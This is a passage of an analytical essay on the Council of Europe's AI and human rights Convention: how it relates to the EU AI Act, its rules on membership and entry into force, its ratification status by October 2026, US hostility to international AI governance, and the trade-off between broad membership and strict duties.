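The European Commission argues that the Convention's principles are "fully consistent and aligned" with the AI Act's objectives. It cites the two texts' shared definition of AI, attention to risk, and similar provisions on transparency and oversight. These similarities are convincing evidence that the EU can comply with both, but that is the weakest sense of "complementary". When the Commission describes what the Convention adds, it points to countries outside the Union. Its argument supports Pejčinović Burić's case for an open treaty better than it supports any claim that people in the EU gain new protection.

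Paulo Cunha, a rapporteur on the treaty in the European Parliament, described it as a kind of constitution for AI. The comparison fits in that the Convention sets broad principles and the AI Act sets detailed rules. It also has some legal basis, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and rank above ordinary EU laws such as the Act. Judges should therefore interpret the Act in line with the Convention where they can. But the Court of Justice will normally strike down an EU law for breaching a treaty only if the treaty provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise, and few of the Convention's provisions are. The Convention also leaves legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, whereas a constitution limits what they may do.

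In October 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, called the planned treaty "an important opportunity to complement the proposed AI Act" by strengthening the rights of everyone affected by AI. It then took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. But on 11 March 2024, as the last round of negotiations began, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". It found the provisions so general and "largely declarative" that countries would inevitably apply them differently, and it was "deeply concerned" that the draft prohibited nothing.

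The statement came three days before the final text, but the Convention still contains no prohibitions and its provisions remain general. The EDPS had also objected to limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and the final compromise on companies only partly met that objection. The Convention falls short of the standard the EDPS set in 2022 for complementing the AI Act.

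Inside the EU, the AI Convention may be most likely to add something through the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Stoyanova notes that the court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who expects it to use the AI Convention in this way. After losing in the national courts, the rejected French applicant could complain to the Strasbourg court that France had failed to protect people from discriminatory hiring software. The judges might then consult the AI Convention's principles on transparency and equality to decide what France should have done. France would not need to be a party to the AI Convention, since in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) the court relied on international standards that Turkey had not accepted.

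France would have a good reply, because the Explanatory Report states that the Convention is not intended "to create new human rights or human rights obligations", and the Convention's principles are too general to settle many cases. Stoyanova concedes that Article 4, the central duty to protect human rights, adds little detail to existing law. The court would have to supply that detail case by case.

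## Is it a global treaty? Membership and the influence of non-European states

For people outside the EU, the Convention's value depends on which governments join it. Countries on every continent could eventually become parties, but most cannot join yet, and those that can join have been slow to do so. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, and the Convention is not yet in force anywhere. Five of the signatories are non-European states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay).

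### Who may join, and when

Article 30 of the Convention allows the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped draft the text to sign. They face no deadline, so Australia or Mexico could still sign. Five of the 11 non-member states are Latin American, and none is African.

Any other country, such as Brazil, can join only by invitation, and only after the Convention has entered into force. The Committee of Ministers must consult the existing parties, all of which must consent, so any one of them can block the invitation. The Committee must also approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority that includes every party with a seat there. The Convention would bind the country just over three months after it accedes.

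Descriptions of the treaty often omit the invitation requirement. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe announced that countries "from all over the world" would be eligible to join after entry into force. The timing is correct, but the announcement did not mention that these countries would need an invitation. Hoxtell goes further and calls the treaty "universally open to accession", which Article 31 does not support.

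The veto is useful because it lets any party keep out governments that violate human rights, as the American negotiators had wanted. But it also means the treaty is open only to countries that the existing parties approve of, much as Pejčinović Burić had implied.

Non-European parties will also have less control over the treaty than European ones. All parties will sit in the Conference of the Parties, but the Committee of Ministers, where only Council of Europe members have seats, approves amendments and invites new countries to join. A country like Japan could still block an amendment, because none takes effect until every party has accepted it. Such a country would also have to help pay for the Conference.

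Article 33 contains a concession that particularly suits the United States and Canada. It lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the constitutional division of powers between its central government and its states or provinces, as long as the central government is bound. The Convention permits no other reservations.

### Why the EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three

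The Convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is a signatory, so it is the first of the five, but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed.

Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and at least three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. The fourth could come from Japan or any other signatory. If the EU countries had joined individually, as they would have under a mixed agreement, any five of them could have brought the treaty into force.

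| Group | May sign | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Non-members that helped draft the treaty | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 1 |

Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are the four members outside the EU that have not signed. Among the non-European drafters, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not signed, and neither has the Holy See.

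Some websites report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. None of those three countries has ratified it, and France has not signed it.

The threshold for entry into force is low. Montenegro, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could meet it together, and the last three have fewer than 200,000 inhabitants between them. If all four ratified in December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. That would be little evidence of global reach, but it would allow countries such as Brazil to seek an invitation to join.

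Recent signatures have come mainly from within Europe. Ten signatories joined on the first day and eleven have followed. The latest was Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The last from outside the Council of Europe was Uruguay, in September 2025.

### The United States since January 2025

The Biden administration signed the Convention four months before it left office. The Trump administration does not appear to have commented publicly on the treaty, but it has repeatedly attacked international AI governance in general.

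Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, took his remarks as a sign that the administration wanted to minimise the role of such bodies. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" and dismissed some international efforts as "purely symbolic". On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

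These objections do not apply very well to the Convention, which creates no body that could control AI centrally. The Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, but each government carries out the treaty through its own laws, which is much what Kratsios meant by local governance. The administration has also left some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Helberg also called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance".

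Article 10 is a more specific obstacle because it commits parties to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities". In New Delhi, Kratsios named equity as one of the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said serve as excuses for bureaucracy. It is hard to imagine the same government asking the Senate to approve that article. Hoxtell, who interviewed a government participant in the negotiations, considers American ratification "highly unlikely" under Trump.

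The United States nevertheless remains on the list of signatories. Trump renounced the American signature of the UN Arms Trade Treaty in 2019, but there is no record of him doing the same with the Convention. A later president could therefore submit it to the Senate without signing it again.

The United States is competing with China for some of the countries the Council of Europe might hope to attract. According to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com story drawing on Reuters reporting, the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to both the American coalition on AI and the rival organisation that China launched in July. The warning does not concern the Convention, and Japan is both a member of the American coalition and a signatory to the Convention. But the American coalition promises secure supplies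 of chips and minerals, and China promotes its openly available models. The Convention mainly brings duties and participation in a conference, which may look unattractive to a government short of computing power.

### The other signatories

The United Kingdom signed the Convention on the first day and has given no date for ratification. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked for one on 3 February 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), and again on 23 June. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the June reply from the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who said that the Convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations" and that it allowed regulation sector by sector, which is the British approach.

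Her answer explains why ratification should be easy but doesn't explain why it has taken more than two years. Clement-Jones also quoted an earlier government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the United Kingdom ratifies. If ministers still intend that, they may have more legal work to do than she implied.

Switzerland has a clearer plan. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Convention and ordered draft legislation for public consultation by the end of 2026, so a parliamentary vote is some way off. Norway may be waiting for its planned AI law.

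Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025 but had not ratified by late October 2026. The United States is unlikely to join soon, so they are the most important test of the treaty's appeal outside Europe. The final text gave both countries most of the leeway on private companies that they had wanted, so if they do not ratify, the treaty's strictness is unlikely to be the reason.

### Did wider membership justify weaker duties?

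The negotiators had to choose between a stricter treaty with fewer members and a looser one that more countries might join. They mostly chose the looser treaty, and commentators disagree about whether that was the right choice.

In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, a 2024 article on the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), Javadi argues that the EU gave way on private companies because the United States might otherwise have left the talks. Javadi also says civil society groups were excluded from the drafting sessions because of the United States. This criticism looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because the United States won its concession and then lost interest in the treaty.

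However, the United States shared responsibility for the weaker text. It had allies on how to treat private companies, some EU countries also wanted confidential drafting, and the EU itself insisted on the national security exemption. Without the United States, the agreement would probably have been stricter on companies, but several other non-European signatories might not have signed.

Javadi would prefer a strong UN treaty that begins with few parties and gradually gains more. He compares the likely result to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The comparison shows the weakness of his proposal, because a strict AI treaty that the United States and China both rejected would not bind the two countries where companies build the most capable systems. Its members could regulate those companies' products in their own markets without a treaty, as the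 EU does with the AI Act.

Five days after the signing, *A first step on the long road to global AI regulation* (2024), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the treaty remarkable as one of the first times the United States and the EU had formally aligned their views on AI regulation. The article also saw a weakness in this, because the text followed what the two sides already had in common. President Biden's executive order, it noted, already gave the United States the kind of public-sector safeguards that the Convention required. The alignment was real, but it was with one administration. The article warned that the coming election could radically change American policy, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

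The Lowy article also criticised the Convention for having "no proper enforcement regime". The criticism is largely justified. A government that ignored its duties would have to answer questions about them when it reported to the other parties, but the Conference cannot compel anyone, and Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. Hoxtell suggests that early members could make the reports demanding, but notes that this might deter others from joining. The Conference would then face the same dilemma between wide membership and strict rules that the negotiators faced.

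The same article urged Australia to sign early and predicted that the Convention would enter into force in 2025, but neither has happened. It also described Asia as "notably absent". Japan has since signed, but China, India and South Korea have not.

Hoxtell, writing for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, views the looser treaty more favourably because its general principles give governments with little experience of AI regulation an inexpensive place to start. Countries can also use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on rights, without joining the treaty. A training course on it in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in becoming observers in the Council of Europe's AI work.

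That interest is the best evidence that the treaty could spread, but the evidence is weak. Observers accept no treaty obligations, and none of the six countries can join until at least three more European governments ratify. Hoxtell also expects the exemptions for security and most private-sector activity to limit what the treaty can achieve, however many countries join. The institute's 2026 summary of Hoxtell's report repeats the conclusion that the treaty's future value will depend partly on ratifications beyond Europe. Without them, Hoxtell warned, the treaty could become "a purely European instrument with global aspirations but little legitimacy".

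The negotiators softened the treaty's duties in 2024 to attract wider membership, but no state outside Europe has ratified it yet. The compromise could still work if Canada, Japan or Uruguay ratifies and others follow.

The treaty will be difficult to tighten later because every party must accept an amendment, and each new member makes that harder. A separate protocol, binding only those that join it, would be more realistic, and the Convention's preamble allows for "further instruments". The EU and Norway could use a protocol to agree on stricter common rules for companies without waiting for the United Kingdom or Japan.
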